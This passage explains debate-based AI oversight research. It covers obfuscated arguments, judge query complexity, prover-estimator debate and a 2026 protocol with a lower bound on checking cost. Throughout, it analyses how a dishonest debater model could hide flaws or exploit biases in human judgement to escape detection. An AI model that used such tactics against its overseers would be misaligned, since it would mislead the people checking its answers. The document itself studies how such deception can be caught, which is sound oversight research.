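The protocols work only if the full written argument exists and Alice can produce it, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a key limitation. They describe their protocols as a kind of process-based feedback, in which the judge supervises how a model reached its answer as well as the answer. A model that gets the right answer by trained intuition must therefore replace that intuition with steps that people can judge.

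*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post by the same team, considers whether such steps must always exist. Human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held conjecture, any such computation can run on a standard computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. A version of the model's reasoning in human-sized steps should then be only polynomially longer than the original. But the post notes that a polynomial can be as large as n¹⁰⁰, which would turn ten of the model's steps into 10¹⁰⁰ human ones. It also describes a hypothetical case in which the full written argument is as long as all of a language model's training text, while the model itself relies on shortcuts that take very little time.

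The argument from the Church–Turing thesis has a further problem. A person could in principle check every multiplication inside a neural network, since the number of multiplications is polynomial, but this would establish only that the network gave a certain answer, not that the answer is right. A judge needs an argument that the answer is right, and the thesis does not guarantee that a short one exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful system may compute something in polynomial time for which no human-checkable record of polynomial length exists.

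Alice could write less by expanding only the step Bob disputes, but according to the post, obfuscated arguments defeat this plan because Bob may not know which step to dispute. Suppose her reasoning has 1,000 steps that only a model can judge, and each breaks down into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The full record has a million entries. If Bob could pick out one of the first 1,000 steps, Alice would need to write only those and the 1,000 below his choice, for a total of 2,000. With k levels of t steps each, she would write k × t entries instead of tᵏ.

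As a remedy, the team proposed letting Bob test whether Alice can solve problems of the kind she claims to have solved. If she says that no number in a certain range divides a huge composite number, Bob could multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of her about the product. He knows the factors, so he can expose a false answer. However, the copy must be unable to tell his test from a real problem, and for some problems in cryptography nobody knows how to create an example together with its solution. The copy could also reply that it doesn't know, and Bob would then have to show that his test was about as hard as the original question. The post leaves open which tasks this approach could cover.

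Debaters must also predict human judgement accurately. In the stochastic protocol with K = 1, if an honest Alice says 75% where the true share is 76%, her error is six times what the judge tolerates, and a dishonest Bob who finds one such step will almost certainly win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debate could work if debaters predict human judgement only approximately, but they have no theorem for this case.

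All these theorems treat what people say as correct by definition, so even predicting people perfectly would not be enough if people are wrong. If most raters overlook a certain statistical flaw, Alice can build her analysis on studies that have it, and Bob can't point to an error that they would recognize. In their slides for ICML, a machine learning conference, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed both obfuscated arguments and questions that human judges systematically get wrong as open problems.

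### How little the judge needs to read

In work published in February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's effort separately. They define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to decide correctly. They use their circuit game, in which Bob names one faulty gate, to show that this number is at most log₂ s + 3 if a circuit of s gates solves the problem.

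They then apply the same method to the judge's own work. In a 2018-style debate, the judge is a program that reads everything both players have said. Alice can write out the value of every gate in a circuit that carries out this program, and Bob can again name one that is wrong. The real judge then checks only that gate. If the circuit has m gates, reading log₂ m + 3 bits is enough. Since m is polynomial in the question's length, n, this is at most a fixed multiple of log n bits.

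This holds for every problem in PSPACE and in the slightly larger class PSPACE/poly, where the program may also use a polynomially long list of hints that depends only on the question's length. The converse also holds, so PSPACE/poly contains exactly the problems that a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits.

The judge can't read much less. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the bits before it, could reach at most about 2^ℓ different positions across all possible runs. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must therefore read at least log₂ n bits, or at least log₂ n − 3 if the judge tosses coins. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor had already shown that for every problem in PSPACE, the judge needs to read only a constant number of bits from the debate itself, as Drucker recounts in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*. That constant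 excludes bits read from the question, which the 2026 definition counts.

For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge reads around 20 bits, however complex the problem is, though 20 is strictly the minimum. If the original judge's circuit has n³ gates, where n is the question's length in bits, their method takes 63 bits. A person can read 20 or 63 bits in moments. No one is likely to prove soon that the judge must read much more. If some problem in NP needed even log₂ n + 6 bits, every circuit for it would have at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound that mathematicians have proved for such problems is about 5n.

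The logarithmic bound applies to bits rather than human judgements. The model has no oracle for human opinion, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many human judgements would be needed in addition. They also ask whether the bound holds when the debaters' computing power is limited.

In the debate about counting primes of up to 200 bits, if a circuit for the original judge's additions and primality test has a billion gates, the new method requires the judge to read only 33 bits. But Bob still needs about 2¹⁰⁰ steps to choose his first half. For every problem that debate can settle in principle, the judge has little to read, and the limiting factor is the debaters' computation.

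## 2025 to 2026: estimating where the flaw is instead of finding it

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because he has to name a false step and cannot find it. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving presented in June 2025, removes that requirement. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice must then pick a subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Bob only has to express reasonable uncertainty about where a mistake might be, and if Alice doesn't know where it is either, she can't exploit his uncertainty.

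### One round

Suppose the debaters agree that caffeine helps college students learn if most of twelve studies are sound and show a benefit. Bob has put the chance of this at 40%, and Alice says that this is too low. She offers twelve subclaims, one for each study, and Bob gives probabilities for them. A trusted source of random numbers draws a "yes" or "no" for every study according to Bob's probabilities, and a simple program checks whether most of the answers are "yes". Alice's reward for the round is

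w × a × (outcome − p).

Here w is the weight of the round, and p is Bob's earlier estimate, 0.4. The outcome is 1 if most of the drawn answers are "yes" and 0 otherwise. The factor a is 1 if Alice called the estimate too low, −1 if she called it too high, and 0 if she called it about right. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

If Bob's probabilities for the studies produce a majority in 90% of draws, Alice earns 0.5w on average. She would have lost the same amount if she had called his estimate too high. If his probabilities produce a majority in 40% of draws, she earns nothing on average, even if 40% is far from the truth, because the reward depends only on whether Bob's new estimates agree with his old one.

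Alice now picks one study, perhaps one that Bob considers 30% likely to be sound and show a benefit, and says that 30% is too low. She splits the claim about this study into subclaims about its sample, measurements and statistics, and they play another round. After the last split, a person judges the remaining claim, and this verdict replaces the random draw. As in cross-examination, a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies the relevant piece of the written argument. Later rounds have larger weights, and the human verdict has the largest. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer to the whole question.

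### One false subclaim in ten

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a contract protects the client from price rises. She supports this with ten subclaims that must all hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. If her opponent, Bob, had to attack one, he would pick a true subclaim nine times out of ten. Instead, he gives each subclaim a one-in-ten chance of being false.

Alice has to bet against one of these estimates. She picks a subclaim and says that Bob's 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. It is also zero if she says the estimate is too high. If she splits the subclaim into ten more in the same way, Bob gives each of those a 1% chance of being false, and her bets still average zero. With q subclaims at each level, Bob's estimate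 of the chance that a subclaim is false is 1/q at the first level and 1/q² at the second.

Bob's estimates for the subclaims must also agree with his belief that the main claim is false. If the draws were independent, all ten subclaims would come out true about 35% of the time, and Alice would benefit from the inconsistency. Bob therefore makes each probability depend on the earlier draws. He gives the first subclaim a one-in-ten chance of being false. If it comes out true, he gives the second a one-in-nine chance, and so on. Exactly one of the ten subclaims then comes out false every time.

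This fails if Alice secretly knows where the flaw is. She can then always pick a true subclaim, call Bob's estimate too low and collect 0.1. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post raised this case, Irving answered much as he had in 2018, saying that the debaters should be similar models and that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or context.

### Probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth

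Alice usually knows something about where her argument is weak. For example, she may suspect the contract's definitions more than its fee schedule. Bob's probabilities then have to reflect everything Alice can use against him, but nothing more. If finding the flaw would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, Bob doesn't need to find it, because Alice hasn't found it either.

A weather forecaster is in a similar position. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and she announces a 30% chance every morning. A bettor with a barometer will make money from her at those odds, but she doesn't need a barometer herself if no bettor has one, because none of them can predict the rain better than she does.

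The proof expresses this idea through tests, which are small programs that can consult Alice's strategy. They include the bets she would make. Let h(x) be the probabilities that Bob gives for the subclaims of question x. They are indistinguishable from the truth, up to a margin δ, if every test f satisfies

|E[f(x, true answers, h(x))] − E[f(x, answers drawn from h(x), h(x))]| < δ,

where E is the average over all the questions that might come up. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced nearly the same notion in 2021 as "outcome indistinguishability". If Bob meets this condition with a small δ, Alice's bets earn her almost nothing on average.

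The proof constructs Bob's probabilities by online gradient descent, which improves a set of numbers through many small corrections. Bob starts by treating all 2^q combinations of answers to the q subclaims as equally likely. If some test can still distinguish his probabilities from the truth by more than δ, he shifts them slightly in the direction that would have reduced the difference. A standard theorem limits the number of corrections to a constant multiple of 2^q/δ², however hard the subclaims are. The finished Bob repeats these corrections for each question, consulting Alice's strategy as he goes.

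However, nobody can run this construction in practice, because each correction requires a comparison with the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a small winning Bob exists, but training would still have to find one. Jacob Pfau, who had written with Irving about safety cases for debate, raised this in the discussion of the post as a possible reason to doubt the result's practical relevance.

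### How much Bob can get away with

Bob's hedging can also hurt an honest Alice. Suppose all ten of her subclaims are true, but Bob says that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. He denies the main claim outright, but he is wrong by only 10 percentage points about each subclaim. If he does this for three levels, his error at the bottom is a tenth of a percentage point, which leaves Alice almost nothing to bet against even though her argument is sound.

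Stability, written ρ, measures how much small errors on subclaims can add to the chance of a wrong conclusion. Suppose Bob's marginal probability of error on each subclaim, taken across all possible draws, is at most t. The argument is ρ-stable if his chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is then at most ρt. In the example with ten subclaims that must all hold, ρ is 10.

Of the twelve caffeine studies, eight are in fact sound and show a benefit. A majority needs at least seven, so two wrong answers are enough to reverse the conclusion. Bob can divide the eight favourable studies into four pairs and call one pair wrong at a time, each with probability t. He then misjudges each study with probability only t, but reaches the wrong conclusion with probability 4t. He can't do better, because every reversal requires wrong answers about at least two of the eight. So ρ = 4, which matches the value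 Li and colleagues give for a majority vote with two-thirds in favour.

The table gives ρ for other arguments with twelve subclaims.

| What the main claim requires | True subclaims | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 12 | 12 |
| At least seven | 7 | 7 |
| At least seven | 8 | 4 |
| At least seven | 9 | 3 |
| At least seven | 12 | 2 |
| Any one | 1 or more | 1 |

Specialists in query complexity, the study of how many inputs an algorithm must look at, already had a name for ρ: fractional block sensitivity. To compute it, list every set B of subclaims whose joint reversal would change the conclusion, and give each set a weight w_B of zero or more. Then

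ρ = the largest possible Σ w_B, provided that the weights of the sets containing any one subclaim add up to at most 1.

In the majority example, each of the four pairs gets weight 1. The value is at least 1 whenever the conclusion depends on the subclaims at all, because Bob can put his whole allowance of error on one set that reverses the conclusion.

### The guarantee and its cost

Let q be the width of the decomposition, d its depth and n the length of the question. The theorem has a completeness part and a soundness part.

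Completeness requires that Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument and that every split is ρ-stable. An honest Alice then has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), no matter how much computing power Bob has, except on the small share of questions where these conditions fail.

For soundness, take any strategy for Alice and any margin η above zero. There is a Bob of size O(q2^(3q)nd²/η²), able to consult Alice's strategy, who keeps her average reward below

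P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Completeness holds because of how the rounds are weighted. With ρ = 4 and three levels, Alice's opening reward is 1/256, the three rounds have weights 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the human verdict has weight 1. Suppose Bob denies a true claim outright, which saves him the opening 1/256. If he then tells the truth about the subclaims, he loses 1/64 for the inconsistency. To stay consistent, he must be wrong by at least 1/4 about some subclaim, and Alice picks that one. If he tells the truth in the next round, he loses 1/16 × 1/4, which is again 1/64. If he lies in every round, his remaining error is at least 1/64, and he loses that full amount at the human verdict. In every case, he loses more than he saved.

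If Alice is always right, she receives at least 1/256 in this example. If she is right 90% of the time, Bob can limit her to 0.9/256 + η, so honesty is rewarded only if η is much smaller than 1/256. In an ordinary recursive debate where Bob picks subclaims at random, he would find a single false leaf among 12³ only once in 1,728 debates. By this measure, the new protocol is a clear improvement for robust arguments.

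To show that training favours honesty, the proof sets η to ε/ρ^(d+1). If the debaters then come close enough to equilibrium, Alice is wrong on less than a share 5ε of questions. Neither part of the theorem spells out what this accuracy costs Bob, but substituting the value of η into the soundness bound gives a size of

O(q2^(3q)nd² × ρ^(2(d+1))/ε²).

This combined formula is derived from the two results, not quoted from either. The bound on Bob's computation grows by a factor of about ρ² with each extra level, while the full tree of subclaims grows by a factor of q. The bound can therefore fall below the work of an exhaustive search only if ρ² is less than q. With twelve studies (q = 12) and ρ = 4, ρ² is 16, so it never does. For three levels and ε = 0.01, the factors 2^(3q) and ρ^(2(d+1))/ε² alone multiply to about 4.5 × 10¹⁹, whereas the tree has 1,728 leaves.

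Wider arguments do better in the long run. If the width is 32 and ρ is still 4, each level doubles the advantage over exhaustive search. But 2^(3q) is now 2⁹⁶, so the advantage appears only after 96 levels, when the tree has 2⁴⁸⁰ leaves. These figures come from an upper bound, and a trained Bob may need far less computation. Most of the computation in the proof comes from having Bob write down a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers. A language model could instead estimate probabilities from repeated samples or from the probabilities it assigns to the words "yes" and "no".

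If the depth d in this formula grows like log n, then ρ^(2(d+1)) is polynomial in n, and so is the computation Bob needs. But if Alice halves a simulation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps a hundred times and both halves must be right each time, ρ is 2 and this factor is 2²⁰². When an argument is robust, the protocol replaces the width with a smaller number, but the computation Bob needs still grows exponentially with depth unless ρ is 1.

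### The correction of July 2026

These statements follow the July 2026 version. The main theorem of the first preprint, from 2025, failed because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. That definition limited Bob's error on each subclaim after every possible sequence of earlier draws, instead of his overall chance of getting the subclaim wrong.

Under the old definition, errors could shrink between the subclaims and the main claim, and ρ could be below 1. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, for instance, if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. But Bob might say that all the subclaims are true with probability 90% and all are false with probability 10%. He then assigns 90% to each subclaim and to the main claim.

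If all the subclaims are true, Bob's conditional probabilities are perfect whenever the first subclaim comes out true, because he is then certain of the rest, but they are completely wrong when it comes out false. The old definition doesn't cover this pattern because it assumes small errors after every draw. But Alice can exploit the large errors in only one debate in ten, which is too rarely to make up for Bob's error about the main claim. The definition counts this pattern correctly when it uses marginal probabilities.

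Summaries written in 2025, including the post, still give the old definition. The correction also affects a comment below the post, where Barnes pointed out that the definition excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof whose steps must all be correct. The corrected theorem covers such arguments, but ρ then equals q. Honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/q^(d+1), so she is no better off than if Bob had searched the tree at random.

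### True arguments that lose

An honest Alice may have no robust argument. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim supported by 50 of 99 published papers. One incorrect paper among the 50 would overturn the majority, so ρ is 50. If the developers set the weights for ρ = 4, Alice has no guarantee of a reward even if all 50 papers are correct.

Soundness doesn't require stability, so Alice can't exploit the rule by making a false claim with an unstable argument. Developers can also watch her average reward. If it stays well below 1/ρ^(d+1), either she is giving wrong answers or she lacks stable arguments that she understands. If it is close to that level and Bob is playing well, most of her answers must be correct.

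Scientists already check for this kind of fragility in meta-analyses, often by dropping one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. But several studies may share a flaw, such as the same faulty data. Brown-Cohen and Irving think the judge needs some reason to believe pieces of evidence are independent before relying on them for stability. They leave open whether a person shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

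Alice must also know the answers to her own subclaims. Irving explained that without this condition, one could make any argument look robust by rewriting the problem as algebra, which spreads each answer over many related values. There would then be plenty of evidence for everything, but neither debater could compute the values it consisted of.

### Averages, equilibria and width

The guarantee applies to averages over a range of questions. With ε = 0.01, Alice may be wrong on nearly 5% of them, and the theorem can't be used to tell which. If one contract in a thousand involves a very large sum, she could be wrong about all of those and still meet the bound. The guarantee also doesn't cover questions that differ from those in training.

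In this Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. The theorem guarantees that Bob has a good response to each strategy Alice might choose, but he may need a different response each time she changes her strategy. Li and colleagues consider this much weaker than having a dominant strategy, which is best whatever the opponent does, and expect it to be harder to train. Their own protocol, from October 2026, makes honesty a dominant strategy and gives a guarantee for each individual question.

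In training, developers should therefore update Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. Guan and Hou (2026) tried a version of this in *When Debate Fails*, using reading-comprehension questions and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Bob's estimates did not reliably become more accurate, and Alice hardly changed her play. They do not think this refutes the theory. Their models were small, their trees were shallow, and they did not test obfuscated arguments, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

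The width q has to stay constant as questions get longer because Bob's size grows with 2^(3q). For a vote among 99 papers, that factor is 2²⁹⁷, or about 2.5 × 10⁸⁹, even though such a vote sounds like a natural way to make an argument robust. Alice could arrange the papers in smaller groups, but this adds levels, and each new level has its own ρ.

Another difficulty is systematic bias in human judgement. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, asked what would happen if people always rated gloomily worded claims as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses where the debate goes, so she could lead Bob to a pair of claims that people judge inconsistently. He would then lose either for disagreeing with people or for contradicting himself. Irving replied that such a bias could make it unsafe even to evaluate every branch in full, without debate as a shortcut. He thought protocols might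 be able to withstand some kinds of systematic error, but this one was not designed to.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes praised the technical work but did not think the result should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the claim of avoiding obfuscation in the paper's title "a bit misleading". When Pfau asked why, she said the protocol does not solve the examples in the original post.

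Prover-estimator debate still cannot distinguish obfuscated arguments from the long, fragile honest ones that concerned Barnes and Christiano in 2020. For example, an honest proof that a number is composite might be split in two at each of twenty levels. Since both halves must hold at every split, ρ is 2, and honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/2²¹, or about one two-millionth. A dishonest Bob can deny that the number is composite while doubting each of the million steps by only about one part in a million. An honest Bob would give the same answers if Alice falsely argued that the number has no factors by claiming that none of a million short intervals contains one.

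Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment, and according to the post, the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes added that a more compact argument does not need to be as stable, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree yields evidence about which debater is dishonest.

Irving hoped for more trials with people and for datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, with the proof visible to the debaters but not to the judge. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics would not show which one the textbook uses. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like.

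## 2026: how many steps honest refutation must cost

Prover-estimator debate lets Bob hedge, but the proof requires Bob to be very large and his estimates to suit the way Alice plays. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which Bob makes no estimates. He looks at how Alice's subclaims combine into her main claim, works out how many would have to be wrong for the main claim to be false, and picks one subclaim at random to pursue. They also proved that no protocol can check the same argument with much less work if the only way to learn people's judgements is to ask for them.

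### One level of the debate

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a simple rule for combining subclaims, such as "the claim holds if most of these papers are correct and support it". Alice answers the main question, splits it into q subclaims and answers "yes" or "no" to each. She loses at once if applying the rule to these answers doesn't give her main answer.

Bob can then object that the decomposition's sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ that the developers set in advance. If he is right, Alice loses. Otherwise, he draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from her answers, and Alice has to split it in the same way. After d levels, the remaining subclaim is small enough for the judge to decide, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

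Suppose a contract protects the client from price rises if it contains a valid price cap and at least two of three lawyers would read the cap as covering fees. Alice claims the client is protected and answers "yes" to all four subclaims, one about the cap's validity and one about each lawyer. Her main claim is false if the cap is invalid or at least two lawyers disagree with her. Bob doesn't know whether either is the case, so he draws one subclaim at random, with a 40% chance for the cap and 20% for each lawyer. If the cap is invalid, he has a 40% chance of drawing it, and he has the same chance of drawing a lawyer who disagrees with Alice if two of them do. If he drew each subclaim with equal probability, he would draw an invalid cap only 25% of the time.

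### Where Bob's probabilities come from

Bob finds these numbers by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem whose goal and constraints are all weighted sums. Its optimal value is the fractional block sensitivity, the measure that matches stability in prover-estimator debate. A set B of subclaims is sensitive if reversing all of them together would reverse the main claim. Each sensitive set gets a weight w_B of zero or more, and the fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible when, for every subclaim, the sets containing it have a combined weight of at most 1.

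In the contract example, the smallest sensitive sets are the cap alone and the three pairs of lawyers. The cap gets weight 1, and each pair gets ½ because each lawyer belongs to two pairs. The total is 2.5.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. In this case the dual gives a weight t_i to each subclaim instead of each set:

minimise Σ t_i over all subclaims i,

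with every t_i ≥ 0, and Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the subclaims in any one sensitive set.

The cap needs a weight of 1, and each lawyer needs ½ so that every pair of lawyers sums to 1. The total is again 2.5. Bob draws subclaim i with probability equal to its weight t_i divided by this total, which is 40% for the cap and 20% for each lawyer.

The two programs also settle any dispute about Bob's objection. If he can list weights w_B that add up to more than ρ, the decomposition is too sensitive. If Alice can list weights t_i that add up to at most ρ, it isn't. A wide argument can have up to 2^q sensitive sets, so the programs may be hard to solve in general, but for votes the solution is a short formula. Suppose the main claim needs at least r true subclaims, and Alice says that s are true. At least s − r + 1 of those must be wrong if the main claim is false. Bob therefore draws from the s subclaims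 with equal chances, and

ρ = s / (s − r + 1).

### Why a lie gets caught

Suppose Alice's main claim is false, and let B be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. Correct answers to all the subclaims would lead to the correct conclusion, so correcting her answers in B would reverse the main claim. B is therefore a sensitive set, and its weights t_i add up to at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, because otherwise Bob would have won by objecting. He therefore draws a subclaim from B with probability at least 1/ρ.

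Alice now has to defend a false subclaim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, the judge sees a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever Alice does. Bob doesn't learn which of her answers were wrong until the judge rules on the last one. He had to identify a false half in the 2018 protocol and give good estimates in prover-estimator debate. Now he only has to understand how the argument is structured, so Alice gains nothing by hiding a flaw where neither of them can find it.

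One debate will usually miss the lie, so the developers have to repeat the debate. If ρᵈ is 64, 64 debates catch a false claim about 63.5% of the time, and 293 debates catch it at least 99% of the time. A constant multiple of ρᵈ log n debates is enough to make the chance of a miss smaller than one over any fixed power of n, the question's length.

Those numbers apply to the example of twelve caffeine studies, eight of them sound, if the argument has three such levels. For the same argument, the bound on Bob's computation in prover-estimator debate was above 10¹⁹, though that bound was loose. In any one debate, an honest Alice only has to split d claims and answer q subclaims at each level. But she must be able to answer every subclaim that Bob might draw, and she needs an argument within the sensitivity limit.

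### Honesty on every question

An honest Alice with such an argument wins every debate, however Bob plays. An honest Bob follows one fixed procedure whatever Alice's strategy, using only the agreed rule and the answers in front of him. Unlike the guarantee of prover-estimator debate, which holds on average, this one holds for every question. Even if Alice lies about only one contract in a thousand, Bob has the same guaranteed chance of catching her on that contract as on any other.

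Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. This is right for Alice but slightly too strong for Bob in a single debate. If he knew that Alice always put her error in the first subclaim, he would do better to pick that one every time. Over a long enough series, an honest Bob almost always wins, so he has almost nothing to gain from exploiting such patterns.

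Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to make training more stable, but their paper is purely theoretical. Single debates would give a weak training signal. With ρᵈ = 64, Alice wins every debate if she is honest, but may still win 63 out of 64 if she lies. Developers could strengthen the signal by rewarding her only if she wins a whole series of debates.

### A clear majority

Suppose a research agent claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. A majority needs 50, so if her conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob draws one of the 66 at random, he then has at least a 17/66 chance, just over a quarter, of picking one she is wrong about. The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9, and Li and colleagues use ρ = 4.

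If the claim about each paper rests on 99 subclaims with the same two-to-one majority, and each of those on 99 more, the tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves, but ρᵈ is only 4³ = 64. ρᵈ can be this small because Alice's main claim can be false only if many leaves are wrong, at least 17³ = 4,913 of the 66³ = 287,496 she relies on.

Even over 293 debates, Alice answers at most 87,021 subclaims, and people judge 293 leaves. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human verdict, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 leaves.

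### A bare majority

If only 50 of the 99 papers support Alice, ρ is 50. With a limit of 4, Bob can object by listing each of those papers as a separate sensitive set, and Alice loses even if all 50 are correct.

The developers could raise the limit to 50, but three such levels would take about 50³ = 125,000 debates. Alice relies on exactly that many leaves, so Bob would do no better than someone who checks them all. Far fewer debates are enough if only the top vote is this close. Bob's chances multiply from level to level, so one bare majority above two levels with ρ = 4 takes on the order of 50 × 4 × 4 = 800 debates. The published protocol sets the same limit for every level, but the proof works equally well with a separate limit for each.

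### A chain in which every step must be right

Now suppose Alice claims that she has carried out a computation of T steps correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the natural way to split this claim: the first half is correct, and the second half is correct. Both must hold, so ρ is 2. After log₂ T levels, the debate is about a single step, and

ρᵈ = 2^(log₂ T) = T.

The number of debates therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the saving disappears. For 1,048,576 steps, Bob has to halve the chain 20 times and has about one chance in a million of reaching a single wrong step. Wider splits don't help. If Alice cuts each stretch into ten parts, there are fewer levels, but ρ rises to 10 and the product is still T.

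Bob can run a million-step computation himself, as in doubly-efficient debate, but he would need a shortcut for one that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

### Why no checker can do much better

A cleverer Bob or better rules might seem able to avoid this cost. To test this, Li and colleagues give the honest side every advantage they can. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker who sees Alice's entire tree, may question her without limit and may toss coins. The checker can learn the human verdict on a leaf only by asking the oracle. If every split in the tree has sensitivity at least ρ, a checker who is to be right with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the verdicts are, must ask at least

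(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

questions. For the three-level tree of two-to-one votes, 99% reliability takes at least 58 questions. Bob's random draws need no more than 293, so they are within about a factor of five of the best possible method.

The proof uses the weights w_B to hide a flaw from the checker. In a world where Alice's claim is true, the checker asks about each leaf with some probability, and these probabilities add up to at most m if it asks m questions. The weights w_B add up to at least ρᵈ over the whole tree, but the sets containing any one leaf have a total weight of at most 1. If one sensitive set is chosen at random in proportion to its weight, any given leaf therefore belongs to it with probability at most 1/ρᵈ. On average, at most m/ρᵈ of the checker's questions fall inside the chosen set, so there is some sensitive set that the checker asks about with probability at most m/ρᵈ.

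In a second world, people would give the opposite verdict on every leaf in that set and the same verdicts everywhere else. Alice's main claim is false there, but the checker sees no difference unless it asks about one of those leaves. In the chain of a million steps, the hidden set is a single step, and a checker that examines a thousand steps will almost certainly miss it.

Alice says the same things in both worlds, so she doesn't need to know where the flaw is. Barnes had objected that prover-estimator debate can't distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are long and fragile. The lower bound shows that, under its assumptions, no protocol can distinguish them with fewer than roughly ρᵈ questions.

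### Older results behind the bound

The same limit appears in work on query complexity unrelated to debate. Aaronson, in *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, considered a verifier who receives a claimed input to a function and spot-checks it at random. The verifier must accept if the claimed input is right, and must reject at least half the time if the function's value on the true input differs from its value on the claimed one. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, explain that the number of spot checks this takes equals fractional block sensitivity up to a constant factor. Aaronson recounts that Raz and others had observed that the verifier needs as many spot checks with unlimited rounds of questioning the prover as with a single message.

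The costs of successive levels multiply, and fractional block sensitivity is the right measure of this growth. Ordinary block sensitivity counts only sensitive sets that don't overlap, so in the contract example it is 2 instead of 2.5. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, discuss a function of six inputs whose ordinary block sensitivity is 4. When copies of the function are nested inside one another, its ordinary block sensitivity grows by a factor that approaches 4.5 per level, so multiplying by 4 at each level would underestimate the cost of a deep argument. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ρᵈ barrier follows from this theory, and restate it for a checker who can also talk to Alice.

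The bound is consistent with the February 2026 result that a judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume all-powerful debaters in that model, so they don't count Bob's search for the faulty gate. The October bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. If Bob can predict human verdicts, he could rehearse the debate against saved copies of Alice and show the judge only a path that ends in a false leaf. People would then give very few verdicts, but Bob would still have to search for that path.

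### What the bound assumes

Each leaf must be a different question. If a hundred clauses of a contract depend on the same definition, answering one question about that definition settles a hundred leaves. The first part of the proof still works, but the number of steps then depends on the sensitivity of the whole tree after merging identical leaves, which may be far below ρᵈ. Two studies that share faulty data are a less clear case. They are different questions, so the theorem allows any combination of verdicts on them, although in reality the verdicts would probably match.

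The theorem also concerns one fixed tree that the checker can see. Showing the checker the whole tree only makes its task easier, so the bound extends to debates that reveal one branch at a time. However, there may be a better argument than the one in the tree. In the RSA-2048 example, nobody can check Alice's tree of intervals, but Bob's primality test gives him a much shorter argument. Rules that let both debaters present an argument could settle some questions that seem impossible to settle when only Alice's tree counts.

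The last assumption is that the checker learns about the leaves only through queries. The theorem has to cover every placement of the errors, including the worst for that checker. A real Bob may know where errors tend to occur, as an experienced code reviewer often does. He may also recognise a false lemma without checking the steps below it. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power or the fact that Bob is as capable as she is. They consider it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement, as the strongest single-prover results would require, but weaker assumptions about its structure may still help.

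### Exponential in depth

The cost ρᵈ is exponential in the number of levels, but this doesn't always make it exponential in the size of the problem. If the depth is at most c log₂ n for a question of length n, then

ρᵈ ≤ ρ^(c log₂ n) = n^(c log₂ ρ),

which is a polynomial. With ρ = 4 and c = 1, it is n². Li and colleagues treat logarithmic depth as the standard setting. A tree of fixed width has logarithmic depth if its number of leaves is polynomial, so in that setting the full written argument is already of polynomial length, and the protocol makes it cheaper to check. For trees of width 99 with ρ = 4, the cost is roughly the number of leaves raised to the power 0.3.

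The table gives ρᵈ for deeper trees of width 99, leaving out the extra factor for high confidence.

| Depth | Leaves | Two-to-one majorities (ρ = 4) | Bare majorities (ρ = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 970,299 | 64 | 125,000 |
| 6 | 9.4 × 10¹¹ | 4,096 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 15 | 8.6 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
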